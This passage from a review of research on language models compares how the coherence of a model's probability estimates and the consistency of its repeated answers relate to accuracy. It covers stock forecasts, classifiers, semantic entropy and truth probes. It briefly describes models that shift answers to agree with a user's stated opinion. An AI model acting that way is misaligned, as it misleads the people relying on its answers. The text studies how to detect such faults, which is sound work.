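Andrews and Sarkar compared more models on a narrower subject. They picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-day pairs. For each pair, they gave every model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked for the probability that each of the fourteen events described earlier would happen the next day.

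GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average arbitrage profit, at 0.0021 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.1994, nearly 100 times as much. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The two rankings nevertheless agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.)

Coherence also separated the models more clearly. Of the 105 possible pairs of the fifteen models, 101 had a statistically significant difference in profit, while only 32 had one in Brier score.

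The Brier scores are close together partly because nobody can predict next-day returns well. As calculated earlier, a forecaster who gives each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25 scores 0.214. One who uses the proportions of a normal curve (0.16, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16) would expect to score about 0.205 if returns followed that curve. All fifteen models scored close to these simple forecasts, so the results don't show whether coherence would identify the better forecaster on questions where skill matters more.

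Incoherence also raises the Brier score directly. A profit of 0.1994 means that every coherent set of estimates differs from the model's by at least 0.1994 on some event. Moving to the nearest coherent set would reduce the total squared error by at least 0.1994² ≈ 0.040, or 0.0028 when averaged over fourteen events. That is about 15% of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores. At least a small part of the link between coherence and accuracy is therefore a mathematical consequence of incoherence, and would exist even if coherent models contained no more information about stocks.

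The training data of several models extends beyond the test period, so they may have seen the actual returns. Andrews and Sarkar point out that this could affect the accuracy scores, and that a model that had memorized every outcome would also be perfectly coherent. Such a model would have a Brier score of 0, but the best score was 0.1966, so no model can have remembered much. GPT-OSS-120B can't have seen the returns because it came out before the test period.

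### How the prompt changes coherence

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt while keeping the same fourteen events. They ran these experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Adds the share of past returns in each range | Lower |
| Adds a forecasting procedure to follow | Much higher |
| Names the company | Slightly higher |
| Names the company and adds a news headline about it | Much higher |
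| Asks about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Asks about two events together, neither of which implies the other | Higher |
| Asks about all fourteen events together | Almost zero |
| Adds an irrelevant remark | Higher for most of the seven remarks, up to about ten times |

The recommended procedure was to calculate the share of past returns in each range, use those shares as starting estimates and then adjust them using judgment. Oddly, this made the model less coherent, even though supplying the same shares made it more coherent. The model may have adjusted the shares differently in each session.

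The irrelevant remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The two remarks with the largest effects were an expression of optimism and a statement that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Mentioning a number can cause incoherence by pulling every estimate towards it. Suppose a model would otherwise give 0.5 to an event and 0.5 to its complement. If the remark moves each estimate a tenth of the way to 0.7, both become 0.52. They then add up to 1.04, and the profit is 0.02, about ten times the model's usual average.

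The profit also rose when the questions were more demanding. When the prompt covered two stocks, adding questions about both stocks together increased the profit by 0.0024. The researchers also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, and found profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. If incoherence reliably indicated inaccuracy, these forecasts would be less accurate than those for the next day, but nobody can check that until the dates arrive.

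The researchers compared only profits, so none of these results shows that accuracy changed along with coherence. For the single prompt with all fourteen events, the direct effect of coherence on accuracy must have been tiny. For a stock with the usual profit of 0.0021, removing the incoherence guarantees a Brier score improvement of at most 0.0021², or about 0.000004. Any larger gain would have to come from better estimates of the returns themselves.

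The experiments weaken comparisons between models. One remark about a gut feeling can change a model's profit about tenfold, and the ranking of the fifteen models is based on a single style of prompt. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge they haven't shown that the ranking would stay the same under other prompts.

### Are a model's incoherent answers less accurate?

Comparing one model's answers requires knowing how wrong each answer is, which is hard to tell from a single yes-or-no outcome. Potash avoided this problem by using questions with exact probabilities. The residual is the gap in log-odds between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other estimates. The table shows how the residual related to error, also in log-odds, for seven models from 2026. The correlations cover 130 comparisons per model, and the last three columns cover only the cases with a residual above 0.5.

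| Model | Average residual | Average error of direct answer | Rank correlation of residual and error | Error of direct answer, residual ≤ 0.1 | Error of direct answer, residual > 0.5 | Error of implied answer, residual > 0.5 | Cases with residual > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 1.19 | 4 |
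| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 32 |

In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors. The direct answers were two to five times as far from the truth when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. But even when the two routes nearly matched, the direct answer was off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average. For a probability near 50%, an error of 0.3 is about 7 percentage points.

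Part of the correlation is mechanical because, by the triangle inequality, a large residual requires at least one of the two answers to be far from the truth. If the errors of the direct and implied answers were independent draws from the same bell curve, the rank correlation between the residual and the direct answer's error would be about 0.37. The observed correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 are higher, though only barely for Claude Haiku 5.5. This baseline is rough because real errors are not independent. The same misreading of the evidence can affect both answers, which lowers the correlation.

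Difficulty probably explains some of the rest. Some of Potash's questions give every number the model needs, while others use phrases such as "most sources are careful". Across all the models, the direct answer's average error was 0.09 on the numerical questions and 0.69 on the verbal ones, where the residuals were generally larger too. A user could tell the two types apart by reading the questions, without a coherence check. The errors on the verbal questions also partly reflect how a model turns a word like "usually" into a number, since the exact answer depends on figures the model never sees.

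A large residual doesn't show whether the direct or the implied answer is less accurate. In the incoherent cases, the direct answers were worse for Gemini, the implied answers were worse for Claude Haiku, and the two were about equally wrong for GLM. Grok's direct answers were slightly worse on average, but each kind of answer was closer half the time. DeepSeek's implied answers were worse, and its main problem was its estimate of the hidden fact. GPT and Claude Opus had too few incoherent cases to judge. Across all cases, including coherent ones, the implied answer was closer only 39% to 49% of the time, so routinely replacing direct answers with implied ones would not be sensible.

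Across the models in the table, average residual and average error have a rank correlation of about 0.85, close to the figure for stock returns but based on only seven models. The link is imperfect, since Gemini and GLM have the same average residual but Gemini's average error is nearly twice GLM's.

### Systems that sort text into categories

Some models are built to return probabilities instead of text. For example, they might estimate the probability that a customer's message asks for a refund, or divide 100% among the teams that could deal with it. The company TypeSafe launched one such system, Jev, in September 2026, and other developers released similar ones. The correct labels for these questions are known, so researchers can easily compare the models' coherence with their accuracy.

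In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 openly released models of this kind on invented cases from twelve areas, such as finance and recruiting. The benchmark has 50 rules, and a model passes a test if its answers miss the rule by at most 0.05. Coherence scores, which are averages of pass rates, ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. Among the 14 decoders, the type of network behind chatbots, accuracy ranged only from 82.4% to 89.2%, while coherence ranged from 64.2 to 83.9.

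Feng also scored a reference model that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability. Its coherence score was 89.4, higher than any real model's, and its accuracy was 39.8%. It falls short of a perfect coherence score because equal probabilities break some of the rules. If two of four options are merged, the merged option should get 0.5, but a model that divides its probability equally among the three resulting options gives it 0.33. Equal probabilities easily satisfy most of the other rules. Real models did worst on rules about complements. The probabilities they gave for a statement being true and for it being false came within 0.05 of adding up to 1 in only 7% of cases on average.

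*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, on 160 items that each have exactly one of three labels, for example whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The probabilities a model gives for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to 1. Jev's sums were off by an average of 0.064. Qwen's were off by an average of 0.293 with token probabilities and 0.122 with stated ones.

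Jev was also more accurate. The label it rated most likely was correct for 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen, a difference of 12 items. This is consistent with a link between coherence and accuracy, but two systems are too few to establish one. Changing only the elicitation method more than halved Qwen's incoherence.

In the same study, incoherence directly reveals an error. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the three probabilities should average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is 0.047 too high whatever the correct labels are. Subtracting 0.047 from every estimate would lower the average squared error by 0.047² ≈ 0.002. As in the stock forecasts, a coherence check can identify only a small part of the error with certainty.

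Li and colleagues also found that Jev's coherence violations averaged 0.142 when it was unsure whether a label applied and only 0.018 when it was most confident. The violations in Qwen's token probabilities were nearly as large when it was confident as when it was unsure. On the items about pairs of sentences, Qwen was more incoherent where 100 human readers disagreed more about the label, with a correlation of 0.45. For Jev the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

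In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) compared Jev with Laya, an open system, on 2,500 sentences from three standard collections. TREC consists of factual questions, while CLINC150 and MASSIVE consist of requests to a digital assistant. Each collection groups specific labels into broad categories. Joy asked the systems to choose a specific label directly, then a broad category, and then a label within each category. Multiplying a category's probability by the probability of a label within it gives a second estimate for that label, which should equal the direct one.

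In the table, category disagreement compares the probabilities given to broad categories with the summed probabilities of the labels in them. The last two columns measure the difference between the direct and rebuilt estimates, separately for cases where the direct answer was right and cases where it was wrong. All three measures run from 0, for perfect agreement, to 1.

| Collection and system | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, rebuilt | Category disagreement | Difference when right | Difference when wrong |
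|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, Jev | 72.2% | 60.4% | 0.219 | 0.146 | 0.130 |
| CLINC150, Jev | 91.0% | 68.1% | 0.349 | 0.272 | 0.374 |
| MASSIVE, Jev | 83.3% | 66.9% | 0.257 | 0.178 | 0.242 |
| TREC, Laya | 28.8% | 34.4% | 0.424 | 0.292 | 0.498 |
| CLINC150, Laya | 23.1% | 44.4% | 0.587 | 0.496 | 0.619 |
| MASSIVE, Laya | 23.8% | 33.0% | 0.689 | 0.464 | 0.606 |

Jev was more coherent and more accurate than Laya on every collection. But Jev was least coherent on CLINC150, where its direct answers were most accurate, and most coherent on TREC, where they were least accurate. The collections have different numbers of labels and categories, so comparisons between them are rough. They still show that an evaluator can go wrong by using a coherence score from one task to judge accuracy on another.

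Within each system, wrong answers usually came with more disagreement than right ones, except for Jev on TREC. The difference was modest for Jev on the other two collections, so a warning based on disagreement would also flag many correct answers.

Jev's incoherence often came from the broad categories. When asked directly about "can you help me pay my electricity bill", it gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1. When asked for a category, it favoured "utility" and gave 0 to "banking", where the collection files bill payments. The rebuilt estimate for "pay bill" was therefore also 0, and the two estimates disagreed because a category name was ambiguous. Laya, by contrast, did badly when choosing from a long list of labels, and splitting the choice into steps helped.

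Laya's scores may be low partly because the test doesn't suit it. Laya's developer warns about questions with many options, and CLINC150 has 150 labels. Shuffling the options changed Laya's direct answer in more than 60% of comparisons on every collection.

### Do coherent people forecast better?

Researchers have asked the same question about human forecasters, often in order to combine their estimates. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked people for extra estimates about related events. They used these to make each person's estimates coherent, and then to combine the whole group's estimates, giving more weight to people whose original estimates were more coherent.

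Suppose one person gives 0.8 to rain and 0.2 to no rain, and another gives 0.5 and 0.9. The first person's estimates are coherent because they add up to 1. The second person's add up to 1.4, so we subtract 0.2 from each to get 0.3 and 0.7. The plain average of the two estimates for rain is then 0.55, or 0.675 if the first person gets three times the weight.

In data from two studies, the method improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average of the original estimates. This suggests that people with more coherent estimates forecast better, since giving them more weight wouldn't otherwise help. But the 30% is the best case and includes the benefit of adjusting the estimates, so it doesn't measure how much more accurate those people were.

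The extra questions also helped with people who say 0.5 when they mean "I have no idea". Such a person may give 0.5 to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes, for a total of 1.5, and so get less weight. Their incoherence is a sign of ignorance, which is a plausible reason for coherence to be linked with accuracy. Checking only a statement and its negation would miss these people, because their two answers of 0.5 correctly sum to 1.

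Results about people may not carry over to language models, because the two can be incoherent in different ways. According to support theory, a psychological account of probability judgments, people's estimates for a statement and its negation add up to about 1, while their estimates for three or more exclusive possibilities add up to more than 1. Li and colleagues found this pattern in Jev, whose estimates for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, but Qwen's token probabilities added up to 0.71.

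### How much does general capability explain?

In most of the comparisons between models described above, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. But the models also differ in size, training and developer, so a more capable model could be better at both forecasting and logic without either skill contributing to the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their correlation.

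Their MMLU results allow a rough check. Let a be the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score, and b the correlation between MMLU errors and the Brier score. If b is smaller than a, the correlation that remains after holding MMLU scores constant is at least

√((a² − b²)/(1 − b²)),

however strongly incoherence and MMLU errors are related. For the ten checks together, this minimum is 0.33 or 0.58 on the news questions and 0.34 or 0.78 on the forecasting-site questions, depending on the measure of incoherence. Taken at face value, knowledge of academic subjects does not explain the whole link. But a multiple-choice exam is an imperfect measure of capability, the researchers could match exam scores to their forecasters only approximately, and these minimums inherit all the uncertainty of a small sample. A better measure of capability might explain much more.

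The gap in coherence between two models is a poor predictor of the gap in their accuracy. Feng's decoders differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. In Potash's test, GLM and Gemini were equally coherent but differed widely in accuracy.

A cleaner test would change one model's coherence without changing its knowledge and check whether its accuracy also changes. Andrews and Sarkar changed coherence this way but did not compare accuracy. Paleka and colleagues made a forecaster more coherent by correcting its answers and found no reliable gain in accuracy. On the present evidence, general capability could account for most of the link between coherence and accuracy across models.

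Differences between models can't explain the link between coherence and accuracy within a single model, because the same model gives both the coherent and the incoherent answers. The more likely causes are that hard questions lead to both incoherence and error, and that when two answers that should agree are far apart, at least one of them must be wrong.

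## Which errors does a consistency check miss, and which does it invent?

A consistency check catches errors only when a model's answers conflict with one another. A model that has picked up a popular myth may repeat it in every session, however the question is worded, and so pass every check. A check can also raise a false alarm if the evaluator misjudges how two questions are related or mistakes random variation for a contradictory belief.

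### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Sampling agreement works well when a model that doesn't know the answer guesses differently each time. Lyu and colleagues found that it beat stated percentages for GPT-4 as well as Codex, with an average Brier score of 0.119 against 0.181. Those tasks had final answers that a program could extract and compare. A program that compares the wording of full sentences would treat "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" as different answers.

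Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solved this problem with a measure of disagreement in meaning, which they present in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They ask a model the same question ten times. Another language model compares the answers and groups together those that imply each other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

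−Σ p_c log p_c.

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and a split of seven, two and one gives 0.80. A version that weights the answers by their token probabilities performed about equally well.

The measure is designed to detect confabulations, which the researchers define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

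Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, where guessing would give 0.5. The probability of the token "True", an elicitation method described earlier, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on labelled answers scored 0.687, and did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions.

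Like sampling agreement, semantic entropy misses a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues say their method doesn't help with such errors, which can come from misconceptions in the training data or from systematic failures of reasoning. Their AUROC includes these errors, so it understates how well semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample. They infer from the good results that arbitrary errors were a large share of all errors. But most of their tests used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023, and the share may differ in newer models.

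*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested newer models as agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. An agent counted as consistent on a task if it used at most two different sequences of actions. On easy tasks, Gemini was right 16.5 percentage points more often when it was consistent, and GPT-5 was right 6.8 points more often. The difference was close to zero for Claude because it got over 90% of those tasks right whether or not it was consistent.

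On hard tasks, 52 of the 61 consistent cases (85%) were wrong. Hard tasks were defined as those on which the models averaged less than 40% correct, so most answers had to be wrong. Even so, a user who relied on consistency would have accepted all 52 wrong results.

### Steady answers to reworded questions

Rewording a question is a stricter test than repeating it, but a model can still give the same false answer to every version. TruthfulQA is a set of questions on which language models tend to repeat common misconceptions. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj and colleagues (2023) had one model write four paraphrases of each question and measured whether other models' answers kept the same meaning. They found little or no correlation between this consistency and accuracy. TruthfulQA is an especially hard case because a widely repeated myth can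 produce the same answer however the question is worded.

Later results on other questions are mixed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared accuracy with the share of answers that stayed the same when the question was reworded, across many combinations of models and benchmarks. The correlation was −0.51 for smaller models and 0.79 for larger ones.

Simple arithmetic may explain part of this pattern. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly in each of two wordings, it can get at most 10% of them wrong in at least one wording, so its answers must match on at least 90%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, its answers could match always or never. A model can therefore be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always picks the first of four options is perfectly consistent under rewording but right only about a quarter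 of the time.

In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the most consistent model was the least accurate, so a clinic choosing by consistency alone would have picked the worst one. The study tested small models on clinical questions asked in several prompt styles. Across the question sets, Gemma 2 scored 0.845 to 0.888 for consistency but answered only 33.0% to 43.5% of questions correctly. Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 0.774 to 0.807, but answered 49.0% to 65.0% correctly. The study concludes that consistency and accuracy are independent, but results from a few small models aren't enough to show that.

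### Are uncertainty methods just clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make a general case against such methods in a position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. Clustering sorts items into groups by similarity, without labels. A program can measure how similar the items in each group are, but this doesn't show that the groups correspond to anything real.

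They argue that the main ways of measuring a language model's uncertainty all give a good score to a model that confidently repeats one false answer. Semantic entropy explicitly sorts answers into groups. Graph-based methods link similar answers into a network and estimate how many separate groups it contains. Their argument also covers P(True), which asks a model whether its own answer is true. Including it stretches the idea of clustering because, as they acknowledge, P(True) need not compare several answers. They argue that it tests whether an answer falls in a high-confidence region of the model's internal states.

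As evidence, they used the model Qwen2.5-32B and one set of science questions to compare the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. For each pair of methods, they calculated the Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either list. It was 0.080 for semantic entropy and P(True), which means that about 15% of the questions on one list were also on the other. Two random lists would share 10%. The closest pair, P(True) and a graph-based method, shared about 37%.

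These methods therefore can't all be good guides to the same uncertainty. The low overlap also fits poorly with the claim that they are essentially the same, but it doesn't show that any particular method fails to detect errors.

The researchers also argue that the results depend too much on settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Near a temperature of zero, a model repeats its answer whether it is right or wrong, so the AUROC of methods based on repeated answers often falls to 0.5.

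The best defense of consistency checks is that they can be useful without catching every error, and an AUROC of 0.79 is far better than guessing. Chen and colleagues argue that such averages mostly reflect easy cases, while the most dangerous errors are the confident and stable ones. They propose measuring how many wrong answers a method flags when false alarms are limited to fewer than 0.1% of correct answers.

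They are right about stable errors, which the developers of semantic entropy exclude from their claims, but their case for relying more on labels is less clear. In the tests described above, the classifier trained on labels did worse than semantic entropy, particularly on unfamiliar questions.

Another reply is that an uncertainty method should report the model's confidence, so high confidence in a falsehood is an error in the model rather than in the method. Chen and colleagues accept that such a report is useful for studying models, but point out that it doesn't help someone decide whether to act on an answer.

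At the same conference, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) defended consistency in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. They argue that some faults are hard to see in any single answer. For example, if a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses, each answer can look reasonable until someone compares the answers given to users with opposite opinions. They also acknowledge that checking a model's calibration requires an outside record of which answers were correct.

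### The search for truth inside a model

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use consistency to find out what a model "knows", even when its answers are false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while processing a text.

For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself. They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe gives p₁ to the "Yes" version and p₂ to the "No" version, training minimizes the average of

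(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers satisfy the negation rule. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have one of only 0.01.

The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards particular answers. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered examples in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall.

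The method still needs a way to tell which of the probe's two groups of answers is "true", because swapping "true" and "false" throughout would satisfy the negation rule equally well. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also describe how one could in principle choose without labels by using statements joined with "and".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the negation rule can't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe can give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the penalty is zero, the lowest possible. This proves that the formula favours no property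 over another, but not that training will find a useless one.

To test what training finds, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. They then tried to tell whether each review was positive from the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Contrast-consistent search and two other label-free methods were accurate without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the words were added. In many of the 50 training runs, contrast-consistent search produced a probe that identified the random word perfectly.

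In a more realistic experiment, the prompt stated whether "Alice", an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative. The researchers chose her opinion at random, and the probes predicted it instead of the review's tone. The researchers caution that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs, and may only detect whether the word describing her opinion matches the last word of the prompt.

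The negation rule also seems to have contributed little to the original success. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, made similar predictions without using the rule. Both methods may have worked because truth happened to be the most prominent difference between the texts.

Burns suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model can better predict internet text if it represents the beliefs of many people and groups. Adding more consistency rules might exclude the "Banana" feature, but an imaginary person's beliefs can obey every rule of probability and still be false.

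Later researchers have tried to remove such distractions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), for example, groups similar pairs of activations and subtracts the averages within each group. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues still found serious problems in the broader tests of *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). On statements from a fact-checking website, most methods tracked political leaning in Llama 3.1 8B even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. Methods trained with labels on easier questions weren't reliable either, and combining approaches only partly helped.

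A label-free method can also fail because the model has no information about what the evaluator wants. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. Its developers tested it on picking the better of two poems, where they preferred poems that mention the sun but didn't tell the model. The method did no better than guessing, as expected, since consistent labels can't reveal an arbitrary preference.

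### When the questions are at fault

A consistency check can also flag coherent estimates as incoherent. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to "it will rain tomorrow" and 0.4 to "it will stay dry tomorrow". These add up to 0.9, which is far enough from 1 to fail the negation check by Paleka and colleagues. But the statements aren't exact negations, because it could snow without raining. If the model gives that outcome the remaining 0.1, its estimates are coherent.

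Different deadlines cause the same problem. A model could coherently give 0.2 to "Switzerland will hold the referendum by the end of 2026" and 0.5 to "Switzerland will not hold it by the end of 2028". The remaining 0.3 is the probability of a referendum in 2027 or 2028.

Paleka and colleagues use GPT-4o to check whether each question's title matches its detailed description, whether the conditions for a "yes" are clear, and whether the question is about real events. Only 242 of more than 500 questions from forecasting sites passed. The researchers also reviewed questions themselves and used their comments to improve the instructions. For combined questions, a program sets the deadline, for instance by taking the latest date among the parts. A language model then rejects groups of questions that lack the intended logical relation, such as a question and its supposed negation with slightly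 different conditions.

The error rate of under 5% mentioned earlier applies to the recorded outcomes, so it affects Brier scores but not consistency scores. To estimate how many faulty groups remain, an evaluator can have people read a random sample. If they find no faults in 100 groups, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

A small share of faulty groups matters most when models rarely fail a check. If 3% of the groups in each set were faulty and GPT-4o failed all of those, removing them would lower its failure rate from 49% to about 47% on the negation checks and from 7% to about 4% on the consequence checks. More than two fifths of the consequence failures would therefore be false alarms.

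### When the answers only look contradictory

Rounding can make coherent estimates look incoherent. If twelve horses have equal chances, each has a probability of 0.083, which rounds to 0.08, so the rounded estimates add up to 0.96. Even smaller changes can matter near 0 and 1. For example, estimates of 0.995 and 0.005 fail the logarithmic-market test when they are rounded up to 1.00 and 0.01.

A change of role can have a similar effect, which is why Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues mention that models answered TruthfulQA better when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who avoids common myths. If a model's estimates differ with and without the professor role, the difference may therefore reflect the different instructions.

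Random variation also causes false alarms. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% in one run and 50% in another, which is no reason to discard it. But larger variation can produce many failures. Suppose a model's estimates average 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 0.07, and about 16% of pairs differ from 1 by more than 0.1 when added. Averaging four answers to each question reduces this to about 0.5%.

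Semantic entropy can also report uncertainty that isn't there. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in different groups because the year doesn't imply the exact date, and flagged the answer as a probable confabulation.

Longer texts make the problem worse. A model writing a biography might continue with the person's family in one attempt and their profession in the next. This changes the topic but doesn't show uncertainty about the facts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the answers.

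The table compares what consistency checks and labels can detect. It assumes that the labels are correct and that there are enough of them.

| Type of error | Does a consistency check detect it? | Do labels detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that changes from one attempt to the next | Yes, through repeated answers | Yes |
| False belief that stays the same in every attempt and wording | No | Yes |
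| Contradictory estimates for related questions | Yes, if the evaluator asks the right questions | Only as lower accuracy |
| Answers that shift to match the user's opinion | Yes, by comparing users with different opinions | Partly; they show wrong answers but not the cause |
| Probe that tracks a character's opinion instead of the truth | No, if the opinion obeys the same rules | Yes, where the opinion is wrong |
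| Faulty question pair | No; it may blame the model | Not directly; each question can still have a correct label |
| Random variation around coherent estimates | Yes, but it may look like a contradictory belief | Only as a slightly worse average Brier score |

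## What happens when coherence becomes the target?

A developer who finds that a model's estimates are incoherent can correct them afterwards or train the model to give coherent ones. Both approaches can improve the coherence score, but the estimates may not become more accurate, and the improved score may no longer be a sign of a good forecaster.

### Correcting a forecaster's answers

Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster, which works on top of an ordinary forecaster. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain tomorrow, and the system uses the negation rule:

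1. A language model writes the related question, "will tomorrow stay free of rain?"
2. The base forecaster answers both questions separately, giving, say, 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain.
3. The system calculates where an arbitrageur in the logarithmic market would move the two prices, and reports the new price for rain.

For the negation rule, the last step amounts to averaging two estimates of the probability of rain in log-odds. The direct estimate is 0.7 and the estimate for no rain implies 0.5, so the system reports 0.60.

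The reported estimates can still be inconsistent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system uses the second answer to correct the first to about 0.55, and the third to correct the second to about 0.65, so the first two answers are still about 0.1 apart. Applying the procedure to its own output can help, but for a rule with two questions, each round doubles the number of answers needed, so four rounds take up to 16.

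The researchers tested the system on GPT-4o-mini with three of their ten rules. It became more consistent on whichever rule they corrected for, most on negation and least on expected evidence. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But they found no reliable improvement on other rules or in accuracy. They call these runs preliminary because cost limited how many they could do.

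### Why the guaranteed gain can go missing

By the dominance theorem, every incoherent set of estimates has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty whatever happens. The missing gain in accuracy is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that every coherent alternative has a lower penalty.

The guarantee covers the total penalty on all the related questions, but an evaluator usually scores only the original one. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to rain and 0.2 to no rain, and the system corrects these to 0.86 and 0.14. If it rains, the squared error on "no rain" falls from 0.04 to 0.02, but the error on "rain" rises from 0.01 to 0.02. The total falls, but anyone who asked only about rain gets a worse forecast. If a model's direct answers are much better than the ones implied by its other answers, mixing the two can make the direct answers worse.

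The gain can also be too small to detect. When two estimates add up to 1.1, correcting them is certain to lower the squared error by only 0.0025 per question. Distinguishing a gain of that size from zero by two standard errors takes about 1,600 independent questions with probabilities near 0.5. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters on two sets of resolved questions, one with 242 questions and the other with 1,000.

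Some gaps are much larger, though. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites, and its average violation was 0.07, seven times the threshold for failing. Correcting those pairs would be guaranteed to improve the total log score by an average of 0.07 per pair. If GPT-4o-mini was similarly incoherent, small gaps can't explain the missing gain. A more plausible explanation is that its direct answers were better than its implied ones.

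Correcting for one rule can also break another. In the first example, the system lowered the estimate for rain from 0.70 to 0.60. If the forecaster gives 0.65 to heavy rain and 0.35 to its negation, the system leaves those answers unchanged, and the estimate for heavy rain is now higher than the estimate for rain.

### Dividing by the confidence in other answers

Correcting a model's confidence in its own answers has worked better. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) argue in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that models tend to accept claims about subjects they have little information about. A model with no information about someone called Kang Ji-hwan might give a probability of 0.6 both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

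Their method, DiNCo, has the model answer a question, suggest alternative answers, and rate its confidence in each one in a separate prompt. It then calculates

normalized confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ),

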